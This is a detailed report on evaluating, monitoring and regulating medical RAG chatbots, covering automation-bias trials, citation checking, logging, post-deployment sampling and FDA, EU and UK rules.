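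| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check 200 questions and reference answers | 20 minutes each | 67 |
| Train two reviewers | 5 hours each | 10 |
| Label 760 test answers | 3 minutes each, two reviewers | 76 |
| Check 300 everyday answers for severe errors | 5 minutes each, two reviewers | 50 |
| Settle disagreements on 15% of the 1,060 answers | 5 minutes each, third reviewer | 13 |
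| **Total** | | **216** |

This is more than five weeks of full-time work for one clinician, not counting repeated runs. Asking the 200 questions three times with live search and three times without documents would add 800 answers, or another 80 hours if both clinicians read them all. A grading model could pick out the questions whose answers changed, so that the clinicians read only those.

Hospitals could also share test questions. Questions about national guidelines are useful to any hospital that follows them, so each hospital would only need to write questions about its own protocols. But if a shared set becomes public, suppliers may adjust their systems to it, and later scores will then overstate how well those systems handle new questions. Each hospital should therefore keep some of its questions private.

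A small clinic can't spend 216 hours on a test. It could limit the chatbot to one task and write 50 questions about the errors it fears most. If the chatbot made no severe errors on them, its true rate of severe errors on questions of that kind could still be as high as 6%. That is too uncertain to rely on the chatbot for drug doses, but the test could reveal a common fault before a patient encounters it.

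## Can clinicians be relied on to catch the errors?

Testing before use can't find every error, so many proposals for medical chatbots rely on a clinician to review each answer. Trials suggest this works only some of the time. Clinicians often do better with a language model than without one, but they also accept many of its wrong answers, even after training and even after reading the cited sources.

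This tendency, called automation bias, is older than chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of heart tracings that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

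### Flawed advice after 20 hours of training

The most direct test with a language model is a randomized trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources.

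Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
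|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

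The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk announcement, describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had ChatGPT's error-free advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of correct advice, and flawed advice may have been only a little worse than none. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented some mistakes, though it clearly didn't prevent all of them.

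Experience seems to give partial protection too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

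### Trials in which the tool helped

Early trials found little benefit from giving physicians a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% and 74%, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources, so the physicians who could use it missed most of the potential benefit.

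A later test of a RAG system had better results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant that searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors working without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, which tilted the comparison in its favor. The paper lists the assistant's manufacturer among its authors' affiliations.

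The study has a control that most research on automation bias lacks. The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 38.8% of these doctors' first diagnoses matched it, compared with 55.8% when doctors could see the suggestion. A doctor and a machine can make the same mistake because the case is misleading, so agreement with a wrong answer isn't always automation bias. The 17-point gap was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be close to zero or considerably bigger.

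### When physicians read the citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a clinician opens the sources, which none of these trials shows. The researchers built CORA, a RAG system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first recorded their own answer. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

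The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one did worse. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, but a second look alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain.

The sources had a strong influence on whether physicians changed their answers.

| Situation | Physician judged at least one source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
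|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The study required them to rate every citation, so they hadn't skipped the sources. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have judged the sources more generously. Still, one would expect the same result from an outdated guideline or a citation about the wrong subject, since both can appear to support the wrong answer.

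According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92, about a third. In the other 644 decisions, where CORA was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67. They would have scored 87.5% by accepting everything CORA wrote, about five points more than they achieved by reviewing it.

This result is a poor argument for dropping the review. The questions came from public exam-style datasets, which may have been in the model's training data. On open-ended questions about newer case reports, CORA with a model from the same Llama 4 family scored only 62.2%. An exam question also contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a clinician may know something about the patient that nobody typed into the chatbot. But the result means a hospital can't assume that a reviewer will remove most of a chatbot's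 errors, or that all of the reviewer's changes will be improvements.

### Why retrieval errors are hard to see

A chatbot writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Fluency probably makes people more trusting, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that tested this directly. The wording may also give no hint of what went wrong, because visible answers often omit the misleading text that influenced them.

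A real citation makes an answer look more reliable. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested models on rare diseases without retrieval and told them to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers, and 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. A clinician who looks up one of these numbers will find a real paper and may take this as confirmation if they read no further. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, found no fabricated citations but did find errors of interpretation even when the citations were accurate.

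Finding an error of interpretation takes longer, because the clinician has to locate the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Lack of time may also make the consequences of deferring worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors more severe. The system wasn't a language model, and the experiment may have had too few cases of automation bias to detect a change in frequency.

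### How often do clinicians open the sources?

No one seems to have published data on how often clinicians open the citations in a medical chatbot, though suppliers could measure this from their own logs. The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that most citations go unread.

The best clue is a 2026 NBC News report on OpenEvidence. The company claims that about 65% of US doctors used its product in April. NBC spoke with over two dozen doctors, administrators, students and others, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Most of the doctors asked said they click on the sources only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*.

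Checking only unexpected results is a sensible way to save time, and it would catch a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug, but it won't catch an error that looks ordinary. It also works badly for newly approved drugs, because doctors may not know what to expect and because wrong-subject citations are more common for these drugs, as Caruzzo and colleagues found.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded what twelve undergraduates did when they used nine chatbots to answer general questions and had to evaluate the accuracy of each reply. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. Their satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. Clinicians making real decisions might check references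 more often, or less often if many patients are waiting.

Health workers don't open every source that a human sends them either. *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches* tracked which links users opened in the search results that a health library sent them. They opened 10% of the 10,381 links to scholarly papers, but 38% of the 88 links to UpToDate, the clinical reference site. They may not have needed to read every paper in a long list, but the difference suggests that a chatbot's citations are more useful if they lead to a short, practical page instead of a full research article.

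Surveys give higher figures, perhaps because people overstate how careful they are. In *Large language model use in dental education*, a survey in several countries, 20.0% of respondents said they always verified a model's answers and 34.1% said they often did. The question covered any kind of verification, including asking a colleague, so these figures don't show how many respondents opened a source.

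### A check for a single answer

The check below has five steps, each aimed at a different error. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence with clinicians.

| Step | Error it can catch | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the stakes are high, write down an answer before reading the chatbot's | A wrong answer that seems right once someone has read it | Partly. The physicians in the CORA study did this, but no group read the advice first |
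| 2. Open the source and find the passage that supports the answer | An invented source or an unsupported claim | Partly. Support predicted whether CORA was right, but every physician checked, so the benefit of checking is unknown |
| 3. Confirm that the passage concerns the same drug, disease and kind of patient | A wrong-subject citation | As software only, in the drug study by Caruzzo and colleagues |
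| 4. Confirm the date, and that no later edition has replaced the document | Outdated advice | No test with clinicians found |
| 5. Look for a current source that disagrees | Disputed advice, or better evidence that the retriever missed | No test with clinicians found |

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this doesn't show which order makes wrong advice easier to resist. Writing down an answer first does at least leave a record of any disagreement with the AI, and the clinician then has to make a deliberate decision to change that answer.

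The second step is worth the effort even though a supportive source can mislead. On 192 questions, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supportive source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't, so an answer without support was almost five times as likely to be wrong. Clinicians should treat missing support as a strong warning, but a supportive source doesn't prove that an answer is right.

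For the patient with two fasting glucose results of 132 mg/dL, a clinician might write "diabetes" and then read the chatbot's advice to order a glucose tolerance test. The clinician would find nothing wrong in the second and third steps, because the 1995 chapter supports that advice and covers the right disease and kind of patient. The table is undated, so the clinician would find the problem in the fourth step only if they checked the date of the handbook. The fifth step leads to the current standards.

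For the embolism figure that Sina Bari's patient brought to him, the third step would have been enough.

For the last two steps, searching the guideline publisher's website is better than asking the chatbot again, because the retriever may return the same passages. If the clinician can't open the source or establish its status, they should use the current guideline directly and leave the chatbot's answer out of the decision.

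Few clinicians could do all this for every question. If the full check took four minutes, a clinician who asked 15 questions a day would spend an hour on it. It makes sense to reserve it for answers that could cause serious harm, such as those about drug doses, advice for pregnant women or children, and decisions to stop a treatment, and for any answer about an unfamiliar drug, whether or not it looks surprising.

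### Designs that prompt checking

Software can make checking faster by taking the reader directly to the evidence. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) describe such a design in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. When a clinician clicks a sentence in a summary of a patient's records, the original note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted. Forty-six clinicians, including students and residents, tried it on invented records and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. They liked being able to check selected statements without citation markers interrupting their reading.

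The study measured how much clinicians liked the design but didn't test whether it helped them find more errors. Two of its three authors work for the company Abstractive Health. The software chooses which sentence to highlight by its similarity to the summary, so it could highlight "no history of diabetes" as the match for "history of diabetes". For a guideline, the display should also include the date, edition and intended patients, which a single sentence can leave out.

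Another option is to show the model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column shows how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's first-choice diagnosis when it was wrong. A range means the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

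| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 showed its reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the advantage of this format disappeared when the researchers compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

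In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers, and *AI Consilium* cites a similar result for visual explanations. An explanation gives clinicians something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Warnings about particular answers have better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. The light was based on the average rating from three language models from other model families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians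 who saw neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. The warning might be less reliable for real retrieval errors, because if the checking models use the same outdated guideline as the chatbot, they could all approve the wrong answer. Showing readers the conflicting sources avoids this problem only if the retriever has found both sides.

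Every warning also takes time to read, and clinicians who see many false ones may start to ignore them all, which is known as alert fatigue. If the warning system works the same way but the chatbot makes fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings will be false. Suppose a warning appears on 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, clinicians will see 45 justified warnings and 95 false ones, so about a third are justified. If a better corpus reduces the wrong answers to 10, they will see 9 justified warnings and 99 false ones, so only one in twelve is justified.

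A hospital could limit warnings to answers about drug doses and treatment changes. If these made up a fifth of all answers and had the same error rate, the 108 warnings per 1,000 answers would fall to about 22. Clinicians would have time to investigate most of those, but would get no warning about errors in the other 800 answers.

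## What should be monitored after deployment, and who is responsible?

A chatbot that passed a hospital's tests in January may be a different system by June, because the supplier may have replaced the language model or the hospital may have added documents. Its advice can also go out of date even if the system stays the same. Clinicians catch only some of the resulting errors, so the hospital has to look for them.

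The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised the problem of devices changing after approval in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the parts that may change include the model, its instructions, the retrieval strategy, the safety filters and the user interface.

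### How a system that passed can fail later

| What changes | How answers can go wrong | Who can notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The new model follows outdated passages that the old one resisted | The supplier, or the company that makes the model |
| The retriever | Useful passages no longer reach the model | The supplier |
| Documents are added | New passages displace the right one | Whoever maintains the corpus |
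| A document expires | The chatbot repeats superseded advice | Staff who follow that guideline |
| The questions | Staff ask about patients or drugs that the tests didn't cover | Whoever reads the logs |

Adding documents can make retrieval worse. Suppose the retriever supplies five passages and the right one ranks fourth. Two new documents that resemble the question more closely would push the right passage to sixth, and the model would never receive it.

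A supplier may also replace the smaller model that turns text into vectors. Vectors from two different models aren't comparable, so the software has to convert every stored passage again. If it skips some documents, they remain in the database but may stop appearing in search results.

Changes to the language model are the hardest for a hospital to detect, because the supplier often rents the model from another company. FDA is asking how device makers could detect such changes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

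### What the logs should keep

Since repeating a question may not retrieve the same passages, the log should keep, for every answer:

- the question and any search query that the system wrote from it;
- the retrieved passages, in order, with the edition of each document;
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the retriever and the corpus;
- the answer, its citations and the time.

The log should include the text of the retrieved passages as well as their titles, because someone may later delete or replace the source document. This takes little storage. At 5,000 words of passages per answer, or about 30 kilobytes, 6,000 answers a month would take up roughly 180 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, since questions may contain details about patients. The hospital should decide when to delete the logs and limit who can read them.

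When a reviewer finds a bad passage, the hospital can search the logs for every answer that used it and contact the clinicians who received those answers.

### Two monthly samples

FDA's discussion paper mentions three ways to monitor a device in use, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A company could repeat its benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of answers, or watch for a decline in performance. The paper doesn't commit FDA to requiring any of these, so the sample sizes and limits below are only suggestions.

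Suppose a chatbot gives 6,000 answers a month and two clinicians check a random sample of 100. They investigate every severe error they find, but treat four or more in a month as a sign that the whole system may have become worse. The table shows how often they would find four or more.

| True rate of severe errors | Chance of four or more in one month's sample | Chance of this at least once in three months |
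|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3% | 35% | 73% |
| 5% | 74% | 98% |

At a rate of 3%, the chatbot would give about 180 severely wrong answers a month, and the sample would not trigger an alert in about two months out of three. A random sample of this size is useful for estimating the error rate over a year, but it would detect a sudden fault too slowly to protect patients.

The hospital can therefore add a second sample of 100 answers from risky cases. Software can find these in the logs by searching for questions about drug doses, children, pregnancy or newly approved drugs, and for answers based on very old documents or on two editions of the same guideline.

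Reviewers shouldn't simply combine the two samples, because risky answers would then count too heavily. The overall rate is

overall error rate = share of risky answers × their error rate + share of other answers × their error rate

If 10% of answers are risky, and severe errors occur in 5% of those and 0.5% of the others, the overall rate of severe errors is 0.95%. Pooling the two samples would give about 3%.

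If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every answer, the 200 answers would take about 33 hours of reviewer time a month. A small clinic could check the risky sample alone, but it would then have no estimate of its overall error rate.

### Running the same questions after every change

A fixed set of questions detects sudden faults much faster. The hospital can reuse the questions from its pre-deployment tests and run them after every change to the model, retriever or corpus, before staff receive the new version. Reviewers then compare each new answer with the previous one, because an unchanged total score can hide new errors.

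If two runs of the same version give different advice on 10 of 200 questions, 12 differences on those questions after an update aren't evidence of a fault. Reviewers should still read all 12, since one could involve a dangerous dose.

Software can send the chatbot 20 of the questions every night to catch unannounced updates. If one answer usually changes each night but eight change one night, the hospital has good reason to call the supplier.

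For a major update, the hospital can also use what Arnold & Porter call "shadow deployment", in which the new version answers real questions in the background while clinicians see only the old version's answers. This tests the new version on the questions staff currently ask, which may no longer resemble the test set. If the original tests included no questions about children and 15% of the logged questions now concern them, passing those tests is little evidence that the chatbot answers questions about children well.

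The fixed set of test questions also goes out of date. When a guideline changes, someone has to revise the reference answers, or the chatbot will be marked wrong for giving current advice. Each confirmed error in everyday use should become a new question.

### Reporting errors and switching the system off

Clinicians need an easy way to report errors, such as a button under each answer that attaches the log automatically. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance that covers reporting. According to a *JAMA* viewpoint, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance advises hospitals to include AI incidents in their existing safety-reporting systems and send confidential reports, without patients' identities, to independent organizations.

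Staff can report only the errors they notice, so the number of reports doesn't measure the error rate. A fall in reports may mean that the chatbot has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking its answers. The random sample helps distinguish between the two.

The hospital should also decide in advance when to restrict the chatbot or switch it off. The conditions below are suggestions, and a hospital might reasonably choose stricter ones.

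| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An answer may have contributed to serious harm | Switch the chatbot off until reviewers know the cause |
| The logs stop recording | Switch the chatbot off, because nobody can trace errors |
| An update causes a severe error on the fixed questions | Return to the previous version |
| Someone finds a superseded document | Remove it from the search and block questions on its subject until the fixed questions pass |
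| The random sample contains four or more severe errors | Limit the chatbot to low-risk tasks during the investigation |

Someone on duty at night and on weekends must have the authority to switch the chatbot off. Staff also need direct access to the guidelines, so that they can still look up information when it is off.

### Example: a guideline withdraws a recommendation

This example is based on the European Association of Urology's real 2025 withdrawal of its advice on sacituzumab govitecan, but the hospital and other events are invented.

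1. **Replace the document.** The pharmacist responsible for the urology documents compares the new edition with the 2024 one and finds that the recommendation has gone. The pharmacist takes the old edition out of the search but keeps a copy for investigations. The hospital blocks questions about the drug for the time being.
2. **Update the questions.** The pharmacist adds three questions about the drug to the fixed set. The new reference answer is that the guideline no longer recommends it, and that earlier editions did.
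3. **Run the fixed set.** The chatbot gets two of the three questions wrong. The new edition has no passage about the drug, so the retriever returns passages about other treatments. The model recommends sacituzumab govitecan from its training and cites the new edition. The pharmacist adds a short, dated notice of the withdrawal to the corpus. The retriever now finds the notice, the chatbot answers all three questions correctly, and the hospital lifts the block.
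4. **Search the logs.** Nine answers used the old recommendation after the association had withdrawn it. Two of them concerned patients who were about to start treatment, so the hospital contacts their doctors.
5. **Watch for further errors.** For the next two months, the risky sample includes every answer about the drug. An oncologist then reports an answer that still recommends it. The log shows that the chatbot found the advice in a local cancer protocol, which had quoted the 2024 guideline.

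Replacing the guideline fixed only part of the problem. Removing the old version left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in training, and a second document, a protocol, repeated the old advice. The pharmacist could have found that protocol sooner by searching the whole corpus for the drug's name.

### US rules for tools that clinicians use

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which brings it under FDA's oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions for this exemption:

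- The software doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as test results, studies or guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing that decision.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

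These conditions are law, but the FDA says its guidance on interpreting them is nonbinding. The current version of the guidance is dated January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued earlier that month.

Many literature assistants could qualify, because the permitted uses include matching a patient's details to guidelines or published research. A chatbot that searches the open web may have more difficulty qualifying, because FDA interprets medical information to mean material such as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines, or other information that someone has independently verified. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

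The guidance only briefly addresses keeping documents up to date. FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify its sources, and gives "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version" as an example. Some of the guidance's examples also specify the current version of a drug's approved labeling. The main text doesn't discuss retrieval or how software should handle sources that disagree.

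In one example similar to RAG's citation problems, a program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but the user can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. FDA classes this program as a device because a clinician can't independently review its recommendations.

The fourth condition requires only that the maker intend clinicians to be able to review the evidence. It doesn't require proof that they review it or find the errors. A chatbot that cited the 1995 diabetes chapter with its date would have disclosed its source, but a busy clinician might still follow the advice. FDA acknowledges automation bias and notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

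The discussion paper may lead to stronger monitoring rules, but it is not even draft guidance. It discusses whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) warns in *Regulating a Moving Target* that its monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, and that FDA has been reluctant to accept this tradeoff for other devices.

FDA is accepting comments on the paper until October 19, 2026, and has received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the official in charge has said the goal is formal guidance. The paper covers medical devices, so any rules based on it might not apply to literature assistants that qualify for the exemption. For those products, the hospital's contract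 with the supplier may matter more than FDA.

### Chatbots for patients

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but under older policies, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. The 2026 guidance leaves patient tools to those policies, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes its lack of detail on them.

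A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because the legal definition of a medical device depends on what a product is for. The FDA regards an activity monitor as a medical device only if its maker intends or markets it for a medical purpose. The maker of a general chatbot could similarly argue that it isn't a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their health.

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether tools for patients carry greater risks, since patients may be less able to recognize a wrong answer. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A conversation can start with general information and gradually move to instructions, so testing single answers may miss the risk.

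Patients also lack the monitoring that a hospital can provide. Nobody runs a fixed set of questions on their behalf when the model changes. Only the company that operates the chatbot has the logs.

### European and UK rules

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. Those duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to CMS, another law firm.

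Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the later date applies to medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body. These devices must already comply with EU medical device law, so the amendment limits some of the AI Act's requirements where device law gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify which requirements. The changes these firms describe concern dates, scope and overlapping duties, not how a hospital should maintain a corpus or handle conflicting guidelines.

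Device law may change too. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) on medical technology describes a December 2025 proposal that would lower the risk class of some software and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days. The longer deadline could delay warnings to other hospitals affected by the same retrieval fault. The proposal isn't law, and a draft European Parliament report suggested more than 130 amendments in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act.

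The UK's medicines and devices regulator has proposed changes to the rules that apply before a device goes on sale. Its survey on the draft regulations closed on June 19, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The firm also sees a shift toward more monitoring after sale, but the draft doesn't yet bind suppliers.

### Who is responsible for what

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance gives hospitals the clearest role. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring each AI tool, match monitoring to the risk, and ask suppliers how they validated their products. A hospital can do the monitoring itself or contract it out. The guidance covers medical AI in general, so each hospital has to decide how to apply it to a retriever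 and its document collection.

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. HIT Consultant reported in 2025 that the two organizations also planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

Covington explains that, for devices, FDA expects the supplier to evaluate the finished product, even if another company made the language model. FDA is considering a system in which model developers would file confidential information once, for several suppliers to use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that suppliers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective.

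The table suggests a division of work that fits this advice. It isn't a statement of any country's law.

| Task | Supplier | Hospital | Individual clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model or retriever | Tests the finished product and gives notice | Runs its fixed questions and accepts or refuses the update | Follows any new limits on use |
| Documents | Maintains the documents it provides | Maintains local protocols and names an owner for each | Reports advice that looks outdated |
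| Logs | Records every answer and gives the hospital access | Protects the logs and reviews the samples | Avoids entering unnecessary patient details |
| Errors | Finds the cause and warns other customers | Contacts affected clinicians and can switch the system off | Reports the error and corrects the patient's care |
| Decisions about a patient | States what the system is for and what it can't do | Allows enough time for checking | Checks high-risk answers and makes the decision |

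The hospital's contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates, provide access to the retrieved passages, let the hospital return to an earlier version, and warn it about errors at other hospitals within a set time. Without access to the passages, hospital staff can't do most of the monitoring described here.

It would be unfair to hold clinicians responsible for every error just because they can open the citation. They can compare an answer with its source, but they can't see a passage that the retriever missed or know that the supplier changed the model overnight. The supplier and the hospital are better placed to prevent errors from these causes.

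Device rules govern what a supplier may sell, but compensation for an injury usually depends on a country's negligence and product-liability law and on the facts of the case. A complete log would help establish those facts, including which passages the chatbot retrieved, which version was running and what the clinician saw.
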